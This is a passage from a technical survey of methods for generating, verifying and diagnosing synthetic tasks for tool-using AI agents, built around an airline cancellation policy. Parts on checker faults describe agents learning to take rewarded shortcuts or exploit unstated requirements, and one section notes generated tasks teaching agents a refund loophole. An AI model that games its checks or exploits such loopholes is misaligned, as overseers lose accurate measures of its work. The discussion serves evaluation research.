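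For an agent that must follow rules, the written policy is a more natural source of situations. The simplest division is in *PolicyGuide* (2026), which separates the τ²-Bench tasks where the agent must refuse from those where it must act. Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, use a finer measure. They split the policy into items and count an item as covered if at least three tasks contain a request that violates it. They do not count tasks to which an item is merely relevant, because nearly every task involves most of the policy and almost any benchmark would then score close to 100 percent.

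The measure is less exact than it looks because language models judge which items each task violates. For the 50 airline tasks of τ³-bench, a corrected successor to τ-bench, coverage was 31 percent with Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the judge and 46 percent with GPT-5.4. The measure also leaves out permitted requests, although Koren and colleagues agree that a good benchmark needs them. In the eight-case example, it would reflect the single refusal but not the differences among the seven permitted cancellations.

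A task can also cover an outcome without testing it. In one τ³-bench task, the customer asks for a cancellation that the policy forbids. *BTS-AgentBench* (2026) reports that the official evaluator gives full marks whether the agent refuses or agrees, as long as the condition the evaluator checks stays the same.

The customer's behaviour is a separate variable, because a vague or insistent customer can lead an agent to the wrong answer in a case it otherwise handles well. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a set of 555 tasks in business software, includes ambiguous requests, adversarial requests and cases where the agent could damage an unrelated record. A single task may require the agent to make a valid update, follow a particular order of steps, give the customer an explanation and leave a protected record unchanged.

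### How GRADUS turns a policy into a list of cases

Ping, Yang and colleagues (2026) built GRADUS to generate training tasks for one existing environment. It needs the environment's policies, tool code and database structure, but no seed tasks. A language model, called the proposer, writes the tasks' content, while ordinary code decides what kind of task to ask for next.

The proposer first writes a "guarded operator" for each action *a*. This is a list of conditions and what follows from each:

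g(*a*) = { *r*₁ ⇒ *q*₁, *r*₂ ⇒ *q*₂, …, *r*_m ⇒ *q*_m }

Each *r* combines conditions with "and", "or" and "not". Each *q* is the resulting change to the database, a follow-up step, a refusal or a failure. The operator for cancellation lists the policy's conditions, with insurance counting only if it covers the customer's reason. Its effects are a refund of every payment and a new status for the reservation. It also specifies that the agent, not the tool, must enforce the conditions.

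The operator for changing flights allows a change of cabin if nobody has flown any part of the trip, enough seats are free and the customer pays the difference. It then overwrites the cabin field. The cancellation operator reads the same field, so the proposer can find the link between the two actions by comparing their entries, which it could not have found from the tools' names alone.

Next, the proposer writes several short blueprints for each operator. A blueprint states the customer's goal, what each party knows and the intended outcome, but contains no names, prices or reservation numbers. Code keeps a shared ledger of every pair of policy and outcome in the blueprints. Each later request to the proposer includes the current ledger, with an instruction to favour pairs that have few examples.

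Ping and colleagues describe the goal behind the ledger as choosing a collection of tasks *D* that maximises

F(*D*) = Σ_u υ(*n*_D(*u*))

within a fixed budget, where every task must pass validation. The sum runs over the units to be covered, *n*_D(*u*) is the number of tasks that exercise unit *u*, and υ is a function that rises more and more slowly. They don't specify υ, but the square root shows the effect. The first task for a neglected combination adds 1 to the total, while the hundred-and-first ordinary refusal adds √101 − √100, or about 0.05. GRADUS only approximates this goal, because the proposer follows the ledger as a prompt and nothing computes the best collection.

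The ledger counts blueprints before anyone knows whether they can become working tasks. A combination could therefore count as covered even if its only task later fails validation. GRADUS reduces this risk by repairing failed tasks where it can instead of discarding them.

Code then picks one of three ways to extend each blueprint, and the proposer either writes the extension or declines if the result would make no sense.

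- A causal extension adds an action whose effect changes the conditions for another. The customer with the old, uninsured economy booking asks for a way around the refusal, and the agent upgrades the reservation to business class and then cancels it.
- A parallel extension adds an unrelated request. The same customer wants more baggage on a second reservation, so the agent must keep the two apart.
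- A repetition applies one action to a set that the customer describes. "Cancel all my reservations except" the second one requires the agent to find every reservation and apply the rule to each. Some qualify at once, one needs the upgrade first, and one has a flight that has already landed.

Code makes the choice, so the proposer can't keep using the structure it writes most easily. Repeating the process up to five times produces long chains. In one example, the customer also asks for a replacement flight that turns out to have no seats.

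Finally, GRADUS varies how the customer makes the request without changing the correct actions. The customer in this example accepts the upgrade only if it costs less than $300, asks for two bags more than their allowance without knowing what the allowance is, and pushes twice for compensation that the policy does not provide. The same structure could be used for a plain request or a confusing one.

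This process produced 1,039 validated airline tasks with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as the proposer. Composition makes the tasks harder. The untrained student model's success rate fell from 87 percent on the shallowest tasks to 17 percent on the deepest.

### Whether the added coverage helped

Ping and colleagues plotted how many distinct combinations of policies and outcomes each method produced as it generated more airline and retail tasks. GRADUS produced 1.4 to 2.9 times as many as the methods they compared it with. The other methods levelled off as they repeated familiar patterns, while GRADUS kept producing new combinations. It also produced up to about five times as many combinations of state-changing actions in the airline domain, and about 1.5 times as many in retail.

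We would expect GRADUS to score higher on policies and outcomes, because its ledger directs the proposer towards the same pairs that this measure counts. The curves also show how many were found but not the total, so we can't tell how much remains uncovered. Testing the agents trained on the tasks gives better evidence.

For that test, the researchers held the proposer (Opus 4.5), the student (Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters) and the amount of data constant. They compared GRADUS with three simpler methods. In the first, the proposer reads the policy and tools and invents tasks freely. In the second, it works from a graph of related tools. In the third, it explores the environment, avoids action sequences it has already used, and writes a request to fit each trajectory. The benchmarks were τ²-Bench and CAR-Bench, which tests an in-car voice assistant on ordinary tasks, ambiguous requests and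 tasks that check for hallucination. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Training tasks | Airline | Retail | Telephone | Car, ordinary | Car, ambiguous | Car, hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | 41 | 40 | 40 | 32 | 40 |
| Free invention | 46 | 53 | 57 | 40 | 44 | 31 |
| Tool graph | 53 | 59 | 62 | 49 | 36 | 46 |
| Trajectory first | 59 | 70 | 71 | 56 | 48 | 52 |
| GRADUS | 71 | 85 | 92 | 76 | 58 | 74 |

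GRADUS beats the best alternative in all six columns, by 10 to 22 points. Its 12-point lead in the airline column amounts to six tasks out of 50, which would be weak evidence without the other five columns.

Comparisons with published datasets are less even. Ping and colleagues trained the same student on three of them, using the same number of tasks. One of the three, CoVe, came from Qwen3-235B, an open model that they also used as a proposer. With that proposer, GRADUS students scored 71 percent on airline tasks and 74 percent on retail tasks, while CoVe students scored 31 and 66 percent. Students trained on WRIT, which came from a different model, scored higher on retail, at 78 percent.

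The matched comparison tests GRADUS as a whole, including its repair of failed tasks, which the three simpler methods lacked. To measure the effect of each part, Ping and colleagues removed the parts one at a time, using Qwen3-235B as the proposer and a student with 30 billion parameters. On the ambiguous car requests, the student scored 43 percent before training and 60 percent after training with the full method. Training without the ledger gave a score of 52 percent, and training without the guarded operators gave 45 percent. Removing the ledger therefore eliminated about half of the gain, and removing the operators eliminated nearly all of it. Scores varied by 3 to 5 points between repeated test runs, so the figure for the ledger is approximate.

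Variation in the customer's wording mattered almost as much as the operators, as one would expect on a test of ambiguity, and the score without it was 46. Ping and colleagues report that the ledger made the largest difference in the telephone domain, where actions have many possible outcomes and a task writer can easily leave out a required diagnostic step.

In all of these experiments, the student was trained and tested in the same environments. Ping and colleagues kept the benchmark's own tasks out of training, but the tools and policies were the same. The gains therefore show that the student improved within a system it had trained on. They don't show that it would follow another airline's rules, or even a revised version of the same ones. That may be enough for a company that wants an agent for its own booking system, but it isn't enough for a developer of a general model.

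### Covering sequences of tool calls

In *A Matter of TASTE*, Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) instead try to cover the sequences of tool calls that correct solutions require. They argue that people who write a scenario first and then derive its solution reach only a narrow selection of these sequences. Their system, TASTE, therefore picks a sequence first and then writes a task that requires it.

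Most random sequences are nonsense, such as changing a reservation after cancelling it. TASTE learns to avoid these with a simple statistical model that picks each tool from the two before it. A language model judges whether each sampled sequence could solve a realistic request, and TASTE keeps separate counts for plausible and implausible sequences. In simplified form,

P(*t* | *c*) ∝ S⁺(*t* | *c*) / S⁻(*t* | *c*)

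where *c* is the two preceding tools, and S⁺ and S⁻ measure how often tool *t* follows them in plausible and implausible sequences. After 3,000 attempts, the judge accepted 87 percent of sampled airline sequences, compared with 7 percent when TASTE chose tools at random.

TASTE draws 2,000 different sequences from the trained model and sorts them into groups, one for each task the benchmark needs. It measures the distance between two sequences by the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one into the other. Replacing a tool with a similar one adds less distance than replacing it with a dissimilar one. TASTE takes the most central sequence of each group, which favours typical patterns over unusual ones. A language model writes the customer's instructions and database records for each chosen sequence. Later steps make the task harder, for example by adding a flight on the right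 route with no free seats.

The 50 resulting airline tasks have 50 distinct tool sequences, while the 50 tasks in a corrected version of the original have 30. The number of distinct three-tool patterns rose from 24 to 333, and the average distance between tasks rose by 124 percent. But the average solution also grew by about 300 percent, from 2.8 calls to 11.4, and longer sequences contain more patterns. Much of the increase in patterns and distance may therefore come from length alone.

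In a more informative comparison, Keren and colleagues compared 100 airline sequences from TASTE with 100 of equal length that OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna wrote when prompted directly. TASTE produced 68 distinct sequences and GPT-6 Luna produced 56. Of the short patterns within the sequences, 84 percent were distinct for TASTE and 49 percent for GPT-6 Luna. GPT-6 Luna used the individual tools slightly more evenly. The researchers did not check how many sequences in either set were plausible.

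In the cancellation example, all seven permitted cases need the same sequence of calls, which looks up the reservation and then cancels it. A benchmark could include that sequence without varying the insurance. Refusals are even harder to tell apart, because the correct response is to change nothing. One of the techniques TASTE uses to make tasks harder compensates for this by having the customer demand something the policy forbids, but its measure of coverage doesn't record whether any particular rule has such a task. The upgrade before a cancellation is a distinct sequence, however, so TASTE could find it without analysing the policy's conditions.

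### Covering many tools for use in unfamiliar systems

GRADUS and TASTE both explore a fixed system. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026; not the DreamGym team) wanted agents that can work with tools they have never encountered, so in *DIVE* they tried to cover a wide range of tools. They collected 373 working tools for general use, finance, biology, medicine and academic research.

To make a task, DIVE picks a starting topic, such as a particular drug, along with 15 to 50 tools and a few sample questions. A language model calls the real tools, then writes a question whose answer follows from the results. It repeats this cycle twice to build a richer question. Since the answer came from actual tool calls, an agent with the same tools has at least one way to find it.

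Chen and colleagues compared two ways to expand the training data. One kept the number of examples at 12,000 and increased the specialist domains the tools came from, from one to four. The other used only web research tasks, with search and browsing tools, and increased the number of examples from 12,000 to 48,000. Training on the 12,000 examples from four domains gave better results on outside benchmarks than training on the 48,000 web research examples. New combinations of the same finance tools also helped, but the benefit levelled off sooner than it did with adding new kinds of tools.

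DIVE's training examples are much more varied than an equal number of web-research examples. Across 48,000 examples of each kind, the agent used 373 tools in 25,084 different sequences for DIVE, compared with 2 tools in 1,231 sequences for web research. Training on the DIVE examples led to an average score of 32.2, compared with 22.5 for the web-research examples.

Some of this advantage may come from overlap with the training domains, because the nine outside benchmarks cover finance and medicine, two of DIVE's own domains. But success also rose on benchmarks whose tools had little in common with the training pool. The full training raised Qwen3-8B from 10.8 to 18.3 percent on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, and from 0.9 to 8.3 percent on Toolathlon, which gives the agent tools from many applications. Varied training therefore seems to help outside the domains it covers,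 though these scores remain low.

DIVE's tasks are questions with answers. They never require the agent to change records or refuse a request under a policy, so they would prepare the airline agent to use an unfamiliar booking tool but not to apply the cancellation rule. For an agent that works in one known system with written rules, it is better to cover policy outcomes and their combinations, while a general agent first needs tasks with many kinds of tools. A developer could do both, training first on data like DIVE's for breadth and then on tasks like those of GRADUS for depth.

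### Situations missing from the ledger

A ledger can show a condition as uncovered only if the condition is on its list. In GRADUS, a language model derives that list from the policy and may miss a condition. The cancellation rule shows how easily this could happen. The GRADUS version requires insurance and a covered reason, while the checks in *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* include only insurance. A ledger built from the shorter version would have no entry for an insured customer whose reason the insurance doesn't cover.

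Some rules aren't in the policy document. Barres and colleagues built τ^τ-Bench to test whether an AI system can construct a working agent for a business. They split the τ-bench policies into single facts, such as one fee or the scope of one rule, and spread them over manuals, customer documents and exported help pages, because real developers have to piece together a company's requirements from whatever records it keeps. An airline's staff may also follow unwritten customs, such as waiving the rule after a death in the family. The developer can find such cases by interviewing staff and reviewing past complaints, then add them to the ledger by hand.

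A policy can also permit every step of a combination that its writers never considered. In the GRADUS example, the agent itself suggests the upgrade to business class. Cancelling refunds every payment, so the customer gets back both the price of the upgrade and a fare that the airline meant to keep. Many airlines would call this a loophole, but GRADUS treats it as the correct solution, and an agent that trains on such tasks will learn to offer it. Before using generated combinations, the developer should ask the airline which of them it wants.

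For harmful behaviour, there may be no complete list of situations to start from. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) generated 1,000 test cases for each of two safety-test environments, then checked the first 10, the first 20 and so on up to the first 100 against rules derived from existing benchmarks. Larger batches kept revealing unsafe patterns that those rules missed, and the paper concludes that complete coverage is impractical.

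Even a complete ledger would not record how often each situation occurs in real life. GRADUS favours situations with few examples, and chains of requests quickly become rarer as they get longer. Two people who reviewed 32 of its hardest airline tasks rated, on average, 27 percent as natural, 53 percent as plausible but unusual and 20 percent as contrived. Rare tasks are still useful in training, because the agent must give the right answer when a customer does make such a request.

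Test scores that count every case equally can give a badly distorted estimate of how an agent will perform in service. Suppose an agent handles seven of eight cancellation cases correctly, or 88 percent, and fails only with old, uninsured economy bookings. If those bookings account for 60 percent of real cancellation requests, the agent gives the wrong answer to most customers who ask to cancel. Only the airline's records can supply that figure, so a developer needs them to weight the results even when every task is synthetic.

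## Checking that a generated task is sound

A generated task can itself be faulty. The database may lack the reservation the customer wants to cancel, or the checker may pass an agent that cancels every booking the customer has. The developer needs to find such faults before using the task, because in the results they look like the agent's own failures and successes.

### Four checks and what each one catches

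*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that diagnoses agents' weaknesses with generated tests, called probes. A probe consists of an environment, an instruction, a checker and a reference solution, which is a sequence of actions that should succeed. The system checks each probe in several ways before the agent attempts it.

The first step is to run the reference solution, which the checker must pass. If it fails, the environment may not run, a record may be missing, or the checker may test for the wrong result. A pass shows that at least one sequence of actions earns the reward, but not that an agent could work out that sequence from the instruction. For example, if the agent's copy of the airline policy leaves out the 24-hour rule, the reference solution still passes because whoever wrote it knew the rule.

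Next, the system runs an agent that does nothing, and the checker must fail it. This catches checkers that accept the starting state. A probe's checker must also pass the reference solution.

When the agent should refuse a request, the correct final database is the unchanged one, so a checker that compares only databases will pass an agent that does nothing. Discarding every task that a do-nothing agent can pass would remove all tasks that consist of a single refusal. It is better to strengthen the checker, for example by requiring the agent to look up the customer's reservation and tell them the decision. The developer can also combine the refusal with another request that the agent must carry out.

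The third check, which requires no rollouts, is to read the checker's source code for conditions that nobody can inspect or that depend on something outside the test. If a checker queries a live website, for instance, its result could change from one day to the next.

Finally, the model that built the probe reviews it in a separate session. The reviewer can read the files but can't run or change them, and it must cite evidence for its verdict from the instruction and the checker. It looks for shortcuts, missing requirements and leaked solutions. A rejected probe goes back to the builder, which has five rounds or 30 minutes to produce an acceptable version.

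A probe can pass both runs and still test the wrong thing. Huang and colleagues build their probes from existing benchmark tasks. One task was to identify the scientist who first predicted thinking machines, but the builder turned it into an unrelated code-editing exercise. Such a probe would run correctly with a matching checker and reference solution, so the system also checks that each probe preserves the original question.

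### What the checks found

Huang and colleagues recorded 1,451 build rounds. The two test runs rejected 349 of them, and the reviewer rejected 638 of the remaining 1,102. At most 464 rounds, about a third, therefore produced an acceptable probe. No recorded rejections came from reading the checker's source, although the reviewer later found hidden conditions in 59 rounds.

The table lists the reviewer's findings. One round can have several, and the airline examples are invented.

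| Finding | Rounds | How it might look in the airline |
|---|---|---|
| A shortcut earns the reward without the intended work | 565 | Cancelling every booking passes, because the checker looks at only one |
| The checker does not evaluate the requested outcome | 323 | The customer wants a refund, but the checker looks only for an apology |
| The checker imposes an unstated requirement | 255 | A refusal must contain the word "ineligible" |
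| The instruction omits a necessary rule | 220 | The agent's policy lacks the 24-hour rule |
| Nobody could follow the instruction as written | 92 | The customer gives a reservation number that doesn't exist |
| The task claims something that the environment does not implement | 81 | The policy depends on flight status, but no tool returns it |
| The reviewer cannot see part of the checker | 59 | A hidden scoring service makes the decision |
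| The environment leaks the solution | 51 | A note in the customer's record gives the right decision |

The reviewer reported a rewarded shortcut in about half of the rounds it saw. The earlier runs could not have caught these shortcuts because neither used one: the reference solution does the work properly, and the empty run does nothing. A developer could add a third run with an agent instructed to earn the reward without doing the task.

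These figures count rounds rather than distinct tasks, so a fault that persists through several rounds of the same probe may be counted more than once. The findings also come from a model, and Huang and colleagues don't report how many of the 638 rejected versions a person would have accepted.

### What broken tasks do to a score

Suppose 10 percent of the tasks in a test are impossible and the agent solves 90 percent of the rest. Out of 100 tasks, it passes 81 and fails 19. Ten of those failures are on impossible tasks, so flaws in the test cause more than half of them.

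More generally, if *b* is the share of impossible tasks and *p* is the agent's success rate on the others, then

score = (1 − *b*) *p*

share of failures caused by the test = *b* / (1 − (1 − *b*) *p*)

The problem gets worse as agents improve. The same 10 percent of impossible tasks accounts for 18 percent of the failures of an agent that solves half of the sound tasks, but 92 percent of the failures of one that solves 99 percent of them. Most of the second agent's failures are therefore not evidence of its weaknesses.

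Tasks that any agent can pass inflate the score instead, and the two kinds of fault can hide each other. If another 10 percent of the tasks reward a shortcut that the agent always takes, its score is 82 percent, almost the same as before, although a fifth of the tasks now measure nothing useful.

How much a faulty task harms training depends on the fault. Under GRPO, an agent learns nothing from a task it always fails, so an impossible task only wastes computing time. A checker with an unstated requirement is worse. If it passes only refusals that contain "ineligible", some correct refusals will happen to contain the word and earn the reward, and the agent will learn to use it. If a checker rewards a shortcut, the agent can learn to take it instead of doing the task.

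Tasks taken from real projects have these problems too. OpenAI estimated in July 2026 that about 30 percent of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software repair, are broken. If all of those tasks rejected correct work, a perfect agent would score about 70 percent. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier audit, *SWE-Bench+* (2024), which attributed 32.67 percent of passing patches to leaked solutions and 31.08 percent to weak tests.

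### Websites on which no one can finish the task

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, looked for faults in the environment itself. They had a language model generate 500 websites in six domains, including banking, healthcare and online shopping, with 6,842 tasks. The sites looked plausible but had an average of 12.4 defects each, which the researchers sorted into four types:

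- structural, such as a link to a page that doesn't exist
- semantic, such as a price field that contains "TBD"
- consistency, such as a product that costs $49 on one page and $59 on another
- feasibility, such as a missing button that makes a task impossible to finish.

Semantic and structural defects were the most common. Feasibility defects were rarer but the most likely to prevent the agent from completing a task, so the total number of defects is a poor guide to how much harm they do.

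Repair begins with ordinary code that checks the site's links, database fields and other formal properties. Four copies of GPT-4, each with its own instructions, then look for the four types of defect. The system merges their reports and ranks the defects by severity, by how many other defects depend on them and by how many pages and tasks they affect. Defects estimated to take more work to repair are ranked lower. The system fixes one defect at a time and rechecks only the affected parts. For a feasibility defect, it adds the missing field, button or page.

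Zhang and colleagues call a task feasible if a search finds a sequence of actions, up to a maximum length, that satisfies the checker. Only 48.6 percent of the original tasks were feasible. The share rose to 90.7 percent after three rounds of repair and ended at 94.8 percent. Defects that could block a task fell from 4.9 to 0.7 per site.

The search can miss a solution that is too long, and it doesn't test whether the checker's condition matches the customer's request. Under this definition, a task with a rewarded shortcut would count as feasible, since the shortcut satisfies the checker. The success rate of human testers is a useful second measure, and it rose from 36.9 to 91.4 percent. When the researchers used only formal rules to check the sites, the feasible share rose slightly, to 53.2 percent, but human success fell to 27.2 percent. The paper doesn't explain why the two measures moved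 in opposite directions.

The repairs also improved training. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model with fewer than 10 million parameters on the repaired sites, and it completed 58.7 percent of tasks on synthetic sites it had not seen. When they removed the verifier for feasibility defects, only 75.6 percent of the training tasks were feasible, and the trained model's success rate fell to 38.5 percent, a larger drop than removing any other part of the system caused.

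### Tools that do not work as described

Song, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvScaler*, checked environments before writing any tasks for them. Each environment is a Python program, with about 19 tools on average. One model, which doesn't see the code, looks at the current state and calls a tool. The call may be deliberately invalid, such as a request to delete a file that doesn't exist. A second model reads the tool's code, the result and the change in state, and judges whether the tool behaved correctly.

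Song and colleagues tested each environment with 100 calls and kept it if at least 85 percent went as expected. They kept 191 of 266 environments. Most of the faults were type or attribute errors in the code, and the next most common was inconsistent handling of the state.

Checking accounts for about $0.77 of the $1.02 that an environment costs, yet the threshold is still fairly lenient. If each of an agent's own calls had an independent 15 percent chance of misbehaving, a rollout of 15 calls would have only a 9 percent chance of avoiding every fault. This is a pessimistic case, because an environment near the threshold may go wrong mainly on unusual inputs that agents rarely use.

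A good result on this test doesn't mean that the tasks are sound, because Song and colleagues generate them afterwards. With the tasks, they generate a set of small functions that each check one condition in the final state. The reward is the share of functions that return "true". They don't describe testing each task with a reference solution or with an empty run, in which the agent does nothing. An empty run would reveal any conditions that already hold at the start. For example, if one function checks that a second reservation remains active, an agent gets credit for that without doing anything. Their evidence for the functions is indirect: stronger models win more often under this scoring.

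The three rejection figures can't be ranked against each other. The ProbeAgent figure counts rejected versions of tests, the website figure counts tasks with no known solution, and the EnvScaler figure counts programs whose tools misbehave. A task in one of EnvScaler's 191 accepted environments could still have every fault in the ProbeAgent table.

### How filtering changes the set of tasks

The simplest response to a failed check is to discard the task. This makes the remaining set more reliable but can also make it easier. Suppose half of the candidates are easy and half are hard, and 80 percent of the easy ones pass the checks but only 30 percent of the hard ones do. From 100 candidates, the developer keeps 40 easy tasks and 15 hard ones, so the set is now 73 percent easy, though nobody chose that proportion. The GRADUS paper, by Ping and colleagues, calls this kind of verification a "hidden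 curriculum selector".

Hard tasks fail more often partly because the generator has more chances to make a mistake. If it handles each rule correctly 95 percent of the time, a task with two rules comes out right about 90 percent of the time, and a task with ten rules comes out right only about 60 percent of the time.

Many filters also keep a task only if a model solves it, but the model may fail a sound task. On τ²-Bench's airline tasks, the open model Qwen3-235B succeeded on 61 percent of first attempts. With four attempts, it solved 84 percent of the tasks at least once, and with feedback between attempts this rose to 88 percent. A filter that allowed only one attempt would have discarded many tasks that the model could solve.

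A developer could compensate by generating more hard candidates. At the survival rates above, generating eight hard candidates for every three easy ones would leave equal numbers of each. But the hard tasks that survive may still be the simplest of their kind, and generating more candidates can't restore a category that the filter removes entirely, such as refusals.

### Repairing the task and the solution together

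GRADUS tries to repair tasks instead of discarding them. A language model inspects an airline's database, turns a blueprint into a concrete task and writes a reference solution. Code immediately runs that solution and returns any errors.

Another model then plays the customer while an agent attempts the task without seeing the reference. GRADUS runs several attempts in parallel. An evaluator, which can see the reference, gives feedback after a poor attempt so the agent can try again. Finally, code runs the reference and the agent's best attempt from the same starting database. GRADUS keeps the task if the outcomes match and the attempt passes the policy checks.

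If the agent's attempt and the reference don't match, GRADUS treats neither as correct by default. It uses a model to identify the fault from their differences. If the attempt is at fault, GRADUS runs more attempts. If the task or the reference is at fault, it sends both back for revision with an explanation, but keeps the blueprint the same.

Ping and colleagues report that the first reference solution was wrong for the customer who wanted to cancel every reservation except one. The task's writer intended one of the other reservations to include a flight that had already departed, so the reference solution refused to cancel that reservation. The agent also refused at first, because the flight's date had passed, but the evaluator told it to check the flight's status. The airline had cancelled the flight, so the customer was entitled to cancel the reservation, and the agent correctly did so.

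GRADUS traced the mismatch to the database and rewrote the task to use a flight that had actually landed. A filter that used the reference as ground truth would have marked the attempt as a failure and discarded the task.

The same task had a second fault. The customer also wanted a replacement flight, and the reference assumed none was available, but the agent could offer a connecting flight. The two outcomes matched only after GRADUS revised the task once more to make the customer insist on a direct economy flight. These changes kept the upgrade before a cancellation, the named exception and the customer's demands for compensation.

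The tasks that GRADUS recovered in later rounds were harder than those it accepted in the first. Medium-hard and hard tasks made up 41 percent of the tasks accepted in the first round, 75 percent of those recovered in the second and 83 percent of those recovered in the third. The effect on the difficulty of the whole collection depends on how many tasks each round added.

Ping and colleagues also checked whether repair led to better agents. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model on tasks written by Qwen3-235B and tested it in τ²-Bench's telephone domain, where it had scored 38 percent before training.

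| How GRADUS treated the training tasks | Score after training, percent |
|---|---|
| Kept the first attempt without verification | 65 |
| Made several attempts and kept one that matched the reference | 68 |
| Also retried with feedback | 71 |
| Also repaired faulty tasks | 75 |

Training on GRADUS tasks, even without verification, produced most of the improvement. Full repair beat simple matching by 7 points. The effects of the individual steps are harder to separate because scores varied by 2 to 5 points between repeated runs.

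Repair doesn't save every candidate task. In a separate experiment, Ping and colleagues used the same loop to create difficult test tasks. Valid tasks made up 82 of 212 candidates for airlines, 222 of 399 for retail and 324 of 512 for an in-car assistant. Since more than half of the airline candidates were still invalid after repair, GRADUS may still favour easier tasks, though probably less than a filter that gives each candidate one chance.

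### How far to trust the reviewers

The loop can also accept a task when the reference and the agent's attempt share a mistake. If both models misread a rule in the same way, their final databases will match. The airline's tools won't block the mistake, since they don't enforce the policy. GRADUS has policy checks for such mistakes, but they can only catch violations of the rules they include.

ProbeAgent is open to the same problem because OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol both builds and reviews the probes. The review runs in a separate session, which stops the reviewer from relying on the builder's reasoning, but the model may misunderstand a rule the same way both times. A different reviewer model would make such shared errors less likely.

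Huang and colleagues replayed reference solutions 225 times in environments where a model acts as the judge, and the verdicts never varied. This consistency doesn't prove that the verdicts were accurate, because a judge that makes the same mistake every time would give the same result.

Reviewing a task more than once does seem to help. Zhang and colleagues compared several kinds of review on the same generated websites. With one GPT-4 reviewer looking for every type of defect, 70.4 percent of tasks ended up feasible. A majority vote among five reviews raised this to 79.6 percent but took almost three times as long. Their own system, with a specialist reviewer for each type of defect, reached 94.8 percent in about half the time of the vote. Dividing the review among specialists evidently worked better than repeating a general review, although the specialist system also had formal checks and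 its own method of repair.

People can check tasks independently, but they usually review only a few. Huang and colleagues examined 20 randomly chosen environments by hand. One had a wrong expected answer, and five others had an ambiguous output format. Some checkers, for example, required fields in an exact order that the instruction didn't specify. These six environments make up 30 percent of the sample, but the sample is so small that the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 52 percent.

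If a random sample of 20 tasks contains no faults, the true fault rate could still be as high as 14 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. To show at the same confidence level that fewer than 1 percent of tasks are faulty, a reviewer would need to check about 300 random tasks and find no faults.

The hand audit also gives some reason to doubt another of the paper's figures. A classification of 940 recorded failures attributed only 1.9 percent to formatting and 3.1 percent to the harness, and counted the other 95 percent as substantive. The 1.9 percent may be too low, because an unstated format is easy to miss when reading a failed attempt. The two results aren't directly comparable, though, since an agent may happen to choose the right format in an ambiguous task. The audit gives no figure for rewarded shortcuts, the fault that the model reviewer reported most often.

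Human reviewers also disagree about whether a task's reference outcome is correct. The two people who rated the realism of 32 difficult airline tasks from GRADUS also judged the reference outcomes, and their verdicts matched on 81 percent of them. On average they judged 87.5 percent correct. Both accepted 25 tasks, and Ping and colleagues used only those in their final test. Both reviewers accepted all 26 of the retail tasks they judged.

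The error rate looks high given that these airline tasks had already passed the entire repair loop. The selection method probably contributed. The researchers kept tasks on which a strong model matched the reference in at most five of eight attempts, and some mismatches can occur because the reference is wrong. Any search for hard tasks will collect some broken ones in the same way.

Developers with little time for human review should start with the tasks that every agent fails. Huang and colleagues reran the reference solutions in nine such environments and all nine passed, which shows that each checker accepts at least one solution. Someone still has to read the instructions, because a reference solution can pass by using a rule that the agent was never given. Tasks that a weak agent unexpectedly passes deserve the same attention, because the agent may have used a shortcut. Developers also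 need to review a small random sample to estimate how many faults remain in the whole collection.

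## Finding an agent's weaknesses and testing what causes them

When an agent fails a task that has passed these checks, the fault is probably the agent's, but the failure alone doesn't show what went wrong. If the airline agent refunds an old, uninsured economy booking, it may have misread the booking date, overlooked the insurance rule, or refused at first and then given in when the customer insisted. A clearer date format would fix only the first problem.

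### What one failed run leaves open

A failure may be partly due to chance. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of work in business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense task in one run and 0.10 in another. Another model, Doubao, scored 0.10 in all three of its runs, which looks more like a consistent fault. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of one coding agent on the same 32 test points. The agent passed 15 points in every run, and of the 17 it failed at least once, it passed 16 in other runs. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) attributes about 54 percent of the variance in its agents' scores to differences between repeated runs rather than to the agents' configuration.

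A failed run can also contain many errors. Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRx*, marked every error in 44 failed runs of Magentic-One, a system of several cooperating agents. They found 295 errors, an average of nearly seven per run. An agent may recover from its first error, and its last error may just be the result of an earlier one.

### Reading the cause from the record

Barke and colleagues look for the critical failure, defined as the earliest error from which the agent never recovers. They annotated 170 failed runs by hand, marking the critical step in each and assigning it one of nine causes, such as misreading a tool's output. Three annotators who labelled the same 30 runs agreed closely, with an average kappa of 0.89 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). But the annotation took 62.5 hours, at 20 to 24 minutes per run.

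The AgentRx system automates this work. A language model turns the tool specifications, any written policy and the run so far into constraints that each step should satisfy. In one retail run, the agent told a customer that 11 T-shirt options were available. AgentRx generated a constraint that this number must match the tool's response, recounted the options and logged a violation. A second model call, the judge, reads the run and the log and picks the critical step. The table shows how often the judge picked the exact step the annotators had marked.

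| Failed runs | Median steps | Judge alone, percent | Judge with log, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, retail | 36 | 29.9 | 42.7 |
| Flash, cloud incidents | 3 | 80.2 | 81.7 |
| Magentic-One | 33 | 32.6 | 34.1 |
| Mixed, from two earlier collections | 10 | 51.9 | 61.5 |

The log helped most in retail and in the mixed set, but the judge still missed the exact step in more than half of the retail runs. Its answer was only 3.8 steps off on average. The paper's headline improvement of 75 percent is a relative gain over an older method, not over the judge alone.

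In a third of the failed retail runs, the annotators decided that the agent had lacked necessary information at the critical step. AgentRx's weakness at detecting this cause therefore matters for customer service. Its judge never identified the cause correctly in the two versions of the system for which Barke and colleagues break down results by cause. The log can also draw attention to a late symptom instead of the original error. In one Magentic-One run, the coordinating agent wrongly assumed that it had downloaded a PDF and planned accordingly, but AgentRx attributed the failure to a safety filter that blocked the agent much later.

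### Changing one step of the run

A recording of a run can't confirm that an error was unrecoverable, because that depends on how the run would have gone without the error. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) tests such claims by returning to the suspected step, having the same agent choose again, and measuring how the outcomes change. If the airline agent succeeds much more often when it redoes its reading of the booking date, the first reading was probably at fault.

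The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) writes the effect of an event *e* in a trajectory τ as
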